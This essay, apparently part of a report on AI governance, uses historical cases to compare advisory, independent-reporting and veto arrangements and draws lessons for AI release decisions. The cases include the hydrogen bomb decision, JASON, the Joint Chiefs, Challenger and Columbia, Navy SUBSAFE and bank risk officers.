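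Galison and Bernstein (1989) show in *In Any Light* that most of the scientists on both sides of the hydrogen bomb debate changed their minds more than once. Fermi supported work on the bomb during the war, opposed it in late 1945, supported it again from early 1947 and turned against it in October 1949. Advisers will sometimes change their minds in response to events, particularly one as significant as the Soviet atomic test. But an opponent can use their earlier statements to suggest that their latest advice reflects only a passing mood.

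On 31 January 1950 Truman met the three senior officials he had asked to review whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. By the usual account, the meeting lasted about seven minutes and Truman asked whether the Soviets could build the bomb. His *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) announced that the commission would "continue its work" on the weapon. In a letter that day, in the *Papers of Harry S Truman* (1950), he ordered the commission to find out whether the weapon was feasible and to settle the pace of work with the Defense Department. This was less than the crash programme that the committee had opposed, so the scientists may have had some effect on the first decision, but any effect ended in March, when Truman approved a much larger effort.

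Secrecy hurt the committee more than its opponents. Its members had asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement, and many scientists outside the debate later regretted being unable to take part. Supporters of the bomb already had allies in the Pentagon and Congress who were cleared to hear the arguments. The written record also hurt Oppenheimer. By 1954 Strauss chaired the commission, and it withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance that year after hearings in which its lawyer read the annex back to him. Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE* quotes him conceding that the annex had opposed the whole programme and not just the crash effort.

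A board deciding whether to release an AI model is in an easier position than Truman was when he decided whether to try to build a hydrogen bomb. The board usually has a finished model, months of test results and the option of a limited release, while Truman didn't know whether the bomb would work. He also had no way to impose rules on the Soviet Union, but an AI company can ask its government to hold its American competitors to the same rules. The argument that "they will build it if we don't" is therefore weaker for a board than it was for Truman, though it still has some force when the competitor is in China.

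### How President Nixon's science advisers lost their committee

After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, President Dwight Eisenhower brought leading scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. He valued the committee partly as a check on what the armed services told him about their own weapons. Its access depended on presidents wanting that check, and by the end of the 1960s Richard Nixon mostly did not want it.

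In 1969 the physicist Richard Garwin, a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee, led a confidential review of a government-funded supersonic airliner. The review recommended ending the funding, but President Nixon continued the project and kept the report private. In 1970 Garwin testified to Congress against the aircraft, speaking for himself and relying on public information, and Congress ended the funding in March 1971. Several former committee members had also publicly opposed Nixon's plan for a defence against ballistic missiles.

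Nixon abolished the committee in 1973. Historians commonly connect this with the public opposition, but he had other reasons. He was cutting the White House staff after his re-election, and he resented academic scientists for opposing the Vietnam War. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, had also already taken over much of the advice on arms control. Presidents had no comparable committee of outside scientists until 1990.

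Garwin's testimony probably did more to stop the airliner than his confidential report had. It may also have helped to deprive dozens of later scientists of the chance to advise a president privately. Whether the testimony was worth that loss depends on how much their private advice would have achieved, which may have been very little under Nixon.

Garwin could appeal to Congress because Congress paid for the aircraft. No legislature pays for an AI company's next release, so an evaluator who testifies can at most encourage a new law. The closer equivalent to Congress is a committee of directors with the power to halt the release, which an adviser can approach without going public. A company that lets evaluators brief its directors freely may therefore have fewer evaluators who take their objections to the public.

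### JASON's advice on Vietnam

JASON is a group of academic scientists, many of them physicists, who have worked on defence problems for the US government since 1960, mostly during the summer and often in secret. During the Vietnam War, the government followed some of the JASON members' advice and may have welcomed the rest.

In March 1967 four members of the JASON advisory group, Freeman Dyson, Robert Gomer, Steven Weinberg and Courtenay Wright, finished a secret report on whether tactical nuclear weapons would be useful in Vietnam. Dyson said they took up the subject after he heard a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs remark that it might be a good idea to throw in a nuclear weapon now and then to keep the other side guessing. They argued that such weapons would achieve little against scattered forces moving through forest. But American troops depended on a few large bases and ports, so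 if the enemy obtained similar weapons from its allies, it could practically destroy the United States' ability to fight there.

The four deliberately left ethics out of the report. Weinberg later admitted that they had largely expected their conclusions from the start, and that he would not have helped write the report if he had expected different ones. This comes close to what Roger Pielke calls stealth advocacy. But a general who had no moral objection to nuclear weapons could still check the military argument. Specialists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, accepted it as credible even though RAND's own war games had been more favourable to nuclear use.

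Seymour Deitchman, a defence consultant, recalled that as far as he knew, talk of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam stopped after the report. But in early 1968 the American commander in Vietnam, General William Westmoreland, began secret planning for their possible use, and President Lyndon Johnson had it shut down. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, already opposed using nuclear weapons when the four wrote their report. The report therefore probably changed few senior officials' minds, but it gave McNamara a technical case to use against his generals. Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying describes the same kind of help.

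McNamara responded much faster to a study he had asked for. In the summer of 1966, a group of scientists told him that bombing North Vietnam had had no measurable direct effect on its ability to fight in the South. They proposed a barrier of electronic sensors along the enemy's supply routes, with aircraft to attack whatever the sensors detected. Historians usually credit JASON with the idea, though Dyson attributed it to a related group known as JASON East. Within weeks, McNamara had appointed a general to build the barrier.

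Many of the scientists had hoped that the barrier would replace the bombing of the North, but the government built the sensor network and kept bombing. An evaluator at an AI company could easily have the same experience. If the evaluator proposes round-the-clock monitoring as a safer alternative to giving an agent access to customers' systems, management may adopt the monitoring and then cite it as a reason to grant the access.

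Unlike a company's safety team, JASON chooses its own members and can turn to another customer if it offends one. In 2002 it refused to admit three people whom DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had proposed. DARPA ended its support, and a more senior Pentagon office took over. When the Pentagon let the group's contract lapse in 2019, the government's nuclear weapons agency offered it another.

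### The Joint Chiefs' right to disagree

Unlike most scientific advisers, military officers have a legal right to get a dissenting opinion to the president. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs the president's principal military adviser. Previously the chiefs had advised as a group, and critics complained that they produced bland compromises that offended none of the armed services. Giving one officer the main role solved that problem but created the risk that the chairman would withhold the others' objections.

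To address this risk, the law lets any other member of the Joint Chiefs who disagrees with the chairman's advice, or wants to add to it, submit an opinion to him. The chairman must present that opinion to the president, the National Security Council or the defence secretary at the same time as his own advice. He must also set up procedures so that these opinions do not unduly delay his advice. Members must give their individual views when the president or the secretary asks for them. They may also make recommendations to Congress after informing the secretary.

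A company could adopt most of this with a one-paragraph rule. The chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has the final say on what the group recommends, so a similar rule there would require the chair to send any member's written dissent to the chief executive and the board's safety committee along with the recommendation. This would add almost no time, because the recommendation is already being sent.

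The law does not settle how hard officers should push their advice, and scholars disagree. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, argues that elected leaders have a right to be wrong, so officers should give honest advice and then carry out a lawful decision even if they think it is wrong. In *Armed Servants* (2003), he counts several common tactics as shirking, including exaggerating what an unwelcome operation would require, leaking to the press and carrying out orders slowly. Other scholars think officers may insist more firmly on being heard, and some think they should resign in protest if a leader ignores them on a grave matter.

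Feaver applied these ideas to the war in Iraq, during which he had served on President George W. Bush's national security staff. In December 2006 Bush visited the Pentagon to hear the Joint Chiefs, who doubted that a troop increase would work and feared that it would exhaust the army. Retired officers, including General Jack Keane, had advised him to send more troops. Bush announced the increase in January despite the chiefs' doubts, but he addressed one of their main worries by also proposing a permanent expansion of the army and Marine Corps.

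Feaver's rule applies less well to a company. Voters can remove a president who ignores good advice, but the people an AI system might harm usually have no vote on who runs the company that released it, which weakens the case for deferring to a chief executive. Scholars are also strict with officers because an army that stopped obeying could take over the state, and a disobedient evaluation team poses no such threat. But Feaver's warning about exaggerated estimates applies equally to evaluators. A tester who says new tests will take three months, knowing they will take three weeks, has taken the decision away from the people responsible for it.

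Military advisers' right to disagree does not protect them from dismissal. In February 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Charles Q. Brown, less than halfway through his four-year term. Several other senior officers were removed at about the same time.

### Replacing the advisers

The Pentagon's civilian advisers are even easier to remove. On 23 April 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ended the service of nearly all of them in a one-page memorandum, *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members* (Department of Defense, 2025). He wrote that the department needed "fresh thinking to drive bold changes". The order spared boards whose members the president or Congress appoints, according to *Pentagon orders sweeping cuts of DOD advisory group members* (Maher, 2025). Hegseth's deputy could also keep individual advisers for national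 security reasons.

The Intercept (2025) connected the dismissals with an interview in which one of Hegseth's former aides had just criticised the Defense Policy Board, which advises on strategy. A review of the department's boards could also explain the timing. *Pentagon launches review of advisory boards* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that the department had begun the 45-day review on 7 March. Hegseth signed the order two days after those 45 days ended.

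The review is better evidence of how the boards depended on the people they advised. Each board's sponsor had one page to explain how the board's advice had benefited the country and how the board "aligns with the President's goals" and Hegseth's priorities. Alignment would have been hard to show for a board that had recently told the department something unwelcome.

Hegseth's predecessors had also removed advisory board members. In the last two months of Trump's first term, acting defence secretary Christopher Miller removed dozens and replaced many of them with the president's supporters. His successor, Lloyd Austin, then ordered the resignation of every member appointed by a defence secretary, which emptied 31 of the 42 panels under review, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon chief purges defense boards; Trump loyalists out* (2021). Austin's officials said that treating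 everyone alike was the fairest way to undo Miller's appointments, but experts with no political role also lost their places.

On 29 January 2026, the War Department (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, announced that it was merging the Defense Science Board, founded in 1956, with the Defense Innovation Board. The new Science, Technology and Innovation Board has 33 members, including Miller. The department said the board would provide "one voice for innovation" in place of "competing recommendations". The board's first assignments included a missile test site in the Pacific and faster delivery of software.

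The two boards' work overlapped, which was a reasonable argument for merging them. But Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) noted that the announcement did not say whether the new board would meet in public, as the Defense Innovation Board had. The article also discusses one of that board's best-known successes, the ethical principles for military AI that it proposed and the Pentagon adopted in 2020. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 does not mention them, and tells officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. The omission does not repeal the principles, but advice may need new supporters when the leaders who accepted it are replaced.

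Fixed terms protect advisers less than one might expect. Members of the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, a leading funder of basic research, serve staggered six-year terms. The White House dismissed all 22 members on 24 April 2026 without explanation, according to Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*. Courts can sometimes intervene. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a federal judge had found the health secretary's changes to an advisory panel improper.

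A chief executive can replace an internal safety committee much more easily, because the press has no list of its members and no judge will review the change. But a company needs its evaluators every day to test its models, while the Pentagon could do without its boards for months. Hegseth did not announce a new Defense Policy Board until the summer of 2026, according to sUAS News' *Department of War Establishes New Defense Policy Board* (2026).

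### When advice got through

Apart from the FDA's votes, the evidence here is a few famous cases, which historians remember partly because the outcomes were dramatic. Readers can use them to identify what may help an adviser, but not to estimate how much it helps.

Governments seem more likely to follow technical advice when they ask for it early. McNamara asked for ideas while he was losing faith in the bombing and had not chosen an alternative. By contrast, Garwin's panel reviewed an airliner only after it had contractors, a budget and supporters in Congress. Good timing is not enough, however. The commission consulted its scientists before any decision on the hydrogen bomb, and the government still rejected their advice. For an AI company, the equivalent time to ask is probably before it trains a model or promises it to customers.

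A narrow question makes advice harder to dismiss. The four JASON members addressed only whether nuclear weapons would work militarily, so nobody could tell them that they had strayed outside their field. The General Advisory Committee gave a broad answer to a broad question, and the Joint Chiefs said it had strayed outside its field. But whoever sets a narrow question also controls what the answer leaves out, as the FDA's advisers discovered with Aduhelm. An evaluator asked only whether a model crosses a threshold has no obvious place to report that the threshold is wrong.

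Secrecy allows advisers to be blunt, and the JASON report would have been much harder to write for publication. But secrecy also makes advice easy to ignore, which is why Nixon could disregard Garwin's panel and proceed with the airliner. The FDA, by contrast, has to overrule its committees in front of patients, investors and journalists. AI companies have real secrets to protect, but they seldom need to keep a committee's vote secret.

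Each group also needed a powerful patron who wanted its advice. Eisenhower wanted scientists who could question his generals, and McNamara wanted an alternative to bombing. But David Lilienthal, who took the General Advisory Committee's case to Truman, had already announced that he was leaving the Atomic Energy Commission. Because patrons retire, lose elections and change their minds, a right to be heard lasts longer if it is written into law or a company's rules, though the Joint Chiefs' experience suggests that it works best with a leader who wants to listen.

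A recommendation can fail because the leader has a rival adviser to follow instead. Truman could choose Strauss over Oppenheimer, and Bush could choose Keane over the Joint Chiefs, without rejecting expertise. An AI company's chief executive can usually find a capable engineer who thinks the safety team is too cautious. Removing the rivals would be a poor remedy, because a leader who hears only one view cannot tell when the experts disagree. Truman knew that his commission had split three to two, and he had both sides' reasons in writing.

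## Does an independent reporting line or a veto work better than advice alone?

President Truman knew that his advisers disagreed, and why, when he decided to continue work on the hydrogen bomb. The officials who approved the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 did not know that engineers had tried to stop it the night before. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died. Since then, many organisations have tried to give technical advisers more than an advisory role. Some give them an independent reporting line, so they report to someone other than the manager whose project they review. Others let them stop the work.

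### The night before the Challenger launch

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of *Challenger*'s two booster rockets to keep hot gas from escaping. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the contract. On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the launch site in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. The engineers presented their concerns to Marshall's managers by telephone that evening, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission).

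A cold O-ring is harder and takes longer to seal a joint. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared using one to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In January 1985 a shuttle had flown with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest yet, and engineers later found jet-black grease behind the first seal in two joints, a sign that hot gas had got past. But gas had also passed a seal on a flight at 75°F, so Marshall's managers doubted that temperature was the cause. Boisjoly replied that much more gas had got through on the cold flight. When they asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't, and that he had been trying to get the data since October.

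The engineers could have made a stronger case with the data they already had from earlier flights. All four previous launches with joints below 65°F had some O-ring damage, compared with three of roughly 20 warmer ones. The discussion that evening concentrated on flights with damage, which hid this pattern.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol therefore had something close to a veto. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might force NASA to wait until April.

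Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion lasted about 30. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again and gave up when they saw nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend the launch. Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to prove to NASA that its boosters were ready, but that evening the managers had found themselves trying to prove that the boosters would fail, and they couldn't. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

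When the call resumed, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Later that night, Mulloy and his superior phoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Aldrich, the launch director and the head of space flight at NASA headquarters all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. At least two of them had also not known that, for six flights in a row, Mulloy had waived a formal launch restriction imposed because of O-ring damage.

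After the seven crew members died, Challenger's launch director, Gene Thomas, said he would not have launched if he had known about the engineers' recommendation not to launch below 53°F. That was easy to say in hindsight, and he might have launched anyway after hearing Marshall's counter-arguments that night, but he would at least have known there was a decision to make.

### Did the managers break the rules?

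The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find misconduct when she began studying the Challenger launch, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The Rogers Commission had described managers who kept serious problems to themselves and waived safety restrictions. After going through NASA's records, Vaughan concluded that the managers had mostly followed the rules. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, she attributes the disaster to "mistake, not misconduct".

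Vaughan's explanation begins almost ten years before the launch. The boosters' designers had not expected any damage to the seals. When a booster came back with seal damage, the engineers treated it as an increased risk, found and fixed the cause, and used tests and calculations to show that the seal still had a margin of safety. They then classified the risk as acceptable. Most flights had no damage, and each new case seemed to have its own local cause, so the engineers gradually accepted damage that would have alarmed them at the start. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. Pressure to keep to the launch schedule contributed, but she thinks it influenced engineers as well as managers, mostly without their noticing. People in NASA's engineering culture also trusted numbers more than intuition, which put Boisjoly at a disadvantage when he had no number to give.

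The two accounts differ most clearly over the failure to tell Aldrich. Mulloy testified that no launch rule covered the temperature of the joints, so nobody needed a waiver and the matter belonged at his level. Aldrich pointed out that managers had to report critical problems to him. Both statements can be true, because the people who had to report a critical problem also decided whether it was critical.

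If the Rogers Commission was right, a direct line from the engineers to the launch director might have saved the Challenger crew. Vaughan's account suggests that it might have helped the night before the launch but not in earlier years, when the engineers themselves recommended flying with damaged seals and would have used the line to report that everything was acceptable. Evaluators at an AI company could lower their standards in the same way if they accepted a slightly worse test result with each new model. The remedy would be to have somebody outside the project who remembers the original standard decide what counts as acceptable.

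### What NASA changed after Columbia

The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office independent of NASA's programmes, with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office in 1986 but did not give it that authority, and safety staff still got most of their funding from the programmes they checked. In 2002 a task force suggested giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" to a launch, so that it could stop any flight.

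NASA had not adopted this idea when the shuttle *Columbia* launched in January 2003. Insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing, and the damage destroyed the shuttle on its return, killing another seven people. While *Columbia* was still in orbit, a team of engineers asked for pictures of the wing, and managers refused. The team then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have proved it, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains. The team's 40-minute briefing became a three-minute item at the meeting of the managers in charge.

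Safety staff attended these meetings but were largely silent. They had the access that Thiokol's engineers lacked in 1986, but it was of limited use because they did not have the means to disagree. The programme paid for their work, and they had little technical capacity of their own.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA set up a technical authority, an engineering office with power over technical requirements and no responsibility for cost or schedule. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, explained in a news report by Warwick that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins." NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly. Only the authority could waive a technical standard, and it would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch.

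In 2005 NASA placed an Independent Technical Authority under its chief engineer. SpaceRef reported that a task group checking NASA's response judged that this met the intent of the recommendations, because it took technical requirements out of the shuttle managers' direct control. But seven of the group's members added a separate statement criticising NASA's leadership and the rigour of its engineering. NASA later moved much of the authority to its field centres. This keeps the engineers close to the work, but also to centre directors who need the programmes' business.

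NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health, funded separately from the programmes they oversee. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, support it despite disagreeing, or formally dissent. If they dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on and their reasons for disagreeing. The dispute then goes up through both the programme's managers and the technical authorities, to the head of NASA if necessary. A dissent does not automatically stop the work, because the programme manager may continue at risk in the meantime.

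A launch in 2006 showed how this could work. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle *Discovery* because foam might still come off the tank. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, overruled them. They did not press the point, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. *Discovery*'s safe return does not prove that Griffin was right, but he heard the objection from the people who held it and took responsibility for rejecting it, neither of which Aldrich could do in 1986.

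### The US Navy's submarines

The nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. Two months later the Navy started SUBSAFE, a programme to prevent flooding and help a submarine surface if it floods. The programme covers the parts that keep the sea out, and the Navy limits how deep a submarine may dive until inspectors have certified it.

SUBSAFE separates powers that the shuttle programme had combined. One organisation owns the technical requirements, and another verifies that each submarine meets them. A programme manager who wants to change a requirement needs approval from both, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. Naval Reactors, which runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion, divides authority in a similar way. It also expects staff to report minority opinions, and if there are none, its leaders must examine the proposal critically themselves.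 Its director serves for at least eight years, long enough to outlast several admirals who want faster decisions. By contrast, OpenAI appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group for one year at a time.

Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told a congressional committee in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. At the old rate, it would have lost about 20 more by now, a difference too large to plausibly be luck.

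It is much harder to say how much of the improvement came from independent authority. In the same decades, the Navy replaced its diesel submarines with nuclear ones, improved its materials and training, and redesigned its submarines' emergency surfacing system. SUBSAFE also brought stricter inspections and better records, which might have prevented accidents even if programme managers had stayed in charge of them. The Navy applied the programme to its whole fleet, so there is no comparable group of American submarines without it.

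Independent checking is also limited by the data it relies on. For about 30 years, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel castings for the Navy's submarines. The inspectors were independent of the shipbuilding schedule, but they depended on the foundry's test results, as an AI company's safety committee depends on its evaluators' data.

The Aerospace Corporation, a US government-funded nonprofit, independently checks Air Force rockets from design to launch and sends the Air Force a formal letter when it considers one ready. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that 2.9% of launches with this checking failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches, and credited the checking with significantly reducing engineering errors. But the figures appear to come from the corporation's own briefings, and the Air Force and commercial customers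 may have flown different rockets, with different budgets and amounts of testing. The difference in failure rates is consistent with independent verification preventing failures, but it is a poor estimate of the size of that effect.

### Chief risk officers in banks

Banks allow a better comparison, because there are many of them and they organised their risk departments differently before the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The chief risk officer, the executive responsible for monitoring how much a bank could lose, reports to the chief executive at some banks and directly to the board at others.

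In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored just over 70 of the largest American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score depended on factors such as whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better returns, and lower tail risk during it. Tail risk reflects how badly a bank's shares did on the worst days of the year. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year also went with lower tail risk in the next.

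This index mostly measures the risk officer's standing inside the bank. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), by Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid, examines the reporting line itself. It covers 372 American banks but has information on risk officers for only some of them. Banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity in the crisis than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More familiar signs of good governance, such as an independent board, did not predict better results and were sometimes associated with worse ones.

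Cautious banks may choose strong risk officers, which is a problem for both studies. Suppose a bank's owners hate losing money. They appoint a respected risk officer who answers to the board and also tell staff to avoid risky mortgages. When the bank survives the crisis, the risk officer appears to have saved it, even though it would have survived anyway.

Ellul and Yerramilli reduced this problem by following the same banks over time, which removes the effect of any caution that stays constant, but not the effect of a cautious new chief executive who strengthens the risk department and cuts risky lending in the same year. Strong risk officers could also look less useful than they are, because a bank that plans to take more risk has more need of one. A more convincing study would examine banks that a regulator forced to change their reporting lines.

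Share returns and return on equity are also imperfect measures of safety because they measure outcomes for a bank's owners, while much of the harm from a bank failure, or from a dangerous AI model, falls on other people. A risk officer who reports to directors may protect shareholders well but do less for outsiders.

### Internal audit and the three lines

Banks and most listed companies divide responsibility for risk into three lines of defence. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI companies should do the same. The table applies the three lines to a decision to release an AI system.

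| Line | Who would do the work at an AI developer | What they would tell the decision-maker | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating teams | Researchers and product staff, who own the risks their work creates | The system is ready, and these are its safeguards | Management |
| Risk specialists | Safety, security and compliance staff, who help the operating teams and challenge them | This is how much risk remains | Management |
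| Internal auditors | A separate team that takes no part in development or release | This is how far you can trust what the others have told you | The board, usually through its audit committee |

Internal auditors are employees but are organisationally independent of senior management. They might ask who chose an evaluator's tests, whether the model's developers also judged the results, and whether earlier tests had correctly predicted how models behaved after release, but they would not usually repeat the tests. They would also check whether the company had followed its own safety framework. Schuett suggests that an auditor who attends the meetings and reads the documents could notice if staff concluded too easily that the framework did not require a pause.

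Auditors could also receive reports from whistleblowers. An engineer could tell them about confidential test results without taking the information outside the company, and the auditors could pass the concern to the directors. If the auditors were independent, this would have been better than a hotline run by management for the OpenAI researchers who lost their jobs in a dispute over outside contacts.

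When Schuett wrote, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function, and the December 2025 review of safety frameworks still gave most companies no credit for one. Some signatories of the European code may have appointed auditors since.

Schuett cites research from other industries that links internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial results. As with the banks, the cause is uncertain, because well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. Schuett acknowledges that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that very few people know both auditing and frontier AI.

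The three lines of defence also have a mixed record in banking. Many of the banks that failed in the financial crisis formally had all three. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the system had given banks a misplaced sense of security. Responsibilities had become blurred, and risk staff often lacked the status to challenge the staff who brought in revenue.

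An internal auditor normally has no veto. If the audit finds that the tests behind a release were badly designed, the directors still have to decide whether to delay the release. Internal audit is therefore most useful to a board that can already stop a release but lacks reliable information. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may be in that position.

### What a veto costs

A veto lets advisers stop a deployment without persuading anybody, so it seems the natural remedy when good advice is ignored. The usual objections are that it causes delays, puts pressure on whoever holds it, lets other people stop worrying about safety, and makes product teams less honest. The evidence is stronger for some of these objections than for others.

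Delay is the most obvious drawback but the least measured. OpenAI's safety committee requested two delays, but the company has not said how long they lasted or what they cost. Schuett suggests, without measuring it, that auditors could have added weeks or months to the six months OpenAI spent checking GPT-4 before its release. He adds that delay can save a company money. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

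The shuttle programme suggests how much work a veto could create. Its list of critical parts included 4,222 whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of these were flying on waivers. More than 36% of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. An authority that had to approve every waiver would have needed a large staff to avoid delaying flights or approving waivers without reviewing them.

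There is much better evidence that people pressure a veto-holder. Hardy promised not to launch over Thiokol's objection, which made Thiokol's recommendation decisive and gave Marshall's managers a strong reason to press Thiokol to change it. Thiokol gave way within a couple of hours because it depended on NASA for business. This is a single case, but the witnesses described it under oath and largely agree on the sequence of events. A veto is therefore worth little if the people who want the launch can dismiss its holder or cut the holder's budget. Directors are harder to pressure in this way than employees, although some of OpenAI's directors also run companies that are its customers.

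A veto can also shift responsibility onto its holder. Once Thiokol had changed its mind, Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing. The signed page reassured the other managers, although the boosters were no safer. Marshall's director, William Lucas, saw it at five in the morning and later gave it as a reason for not telling anyone above him about the dispute.

Banks may have had the same problem on a larger scale. In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin studied 157 large American banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that those which appointed chief risk officers later held more of the new, risky kinds of derivatives. They suggest that traders watched their own risks less carefully once somebody else had the job, and that the risk officers favoured taking more risk to raise returns. They did not observe the traders' reasoning directly, and banks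 that were about to expand into derivatives may have hired risk officers for that purpose. The result is hard to reconcile with Ellul and Yerramilli's, unless the effect depends on how much authority a risk officer has and not merely on whether a bank has one.

The fear that a veto makes product teams less candid rests mostly on theory, such as Adams and Ferreira's model of friendly boards, but the way people classify problems offers some indirect support. NASA required staff to log every flight anomaly and send it to Aldrich's office for review, but the booster managers did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never reached his list. Vaughan would say that they sincerely thought the erosion was normal. Even so, people have a reason to avoid a word if using it has serious consequences, as Williams and Freund observed of the thresholds in Anthropic's old safety policy. This is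 a good argument for letting the technical authority decide what counts as an anomaly, as the Columbia investigators recommended.

A company could avoid some of these problems by giving its advisers a temporary hold instead of a final veto. The head of safety could stop a release until a committee of directors either agreed or overruled the objection in writing, with reasons. People would have less reason to pressure the head of safety, who would no longer have the last word, and the directors could not claim afterwards that they had relied on the adviser's signature. The delay would last only until the committee met. Griffin's decision to launch *Discovery* came close to this arrangement, except that he also ran the agency whose schedule was at stake. An AI company would do better to give the power to overrule to directors who aren't responsible for the launch, and to make sure that the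 head of safety can explain the objection to them in person.
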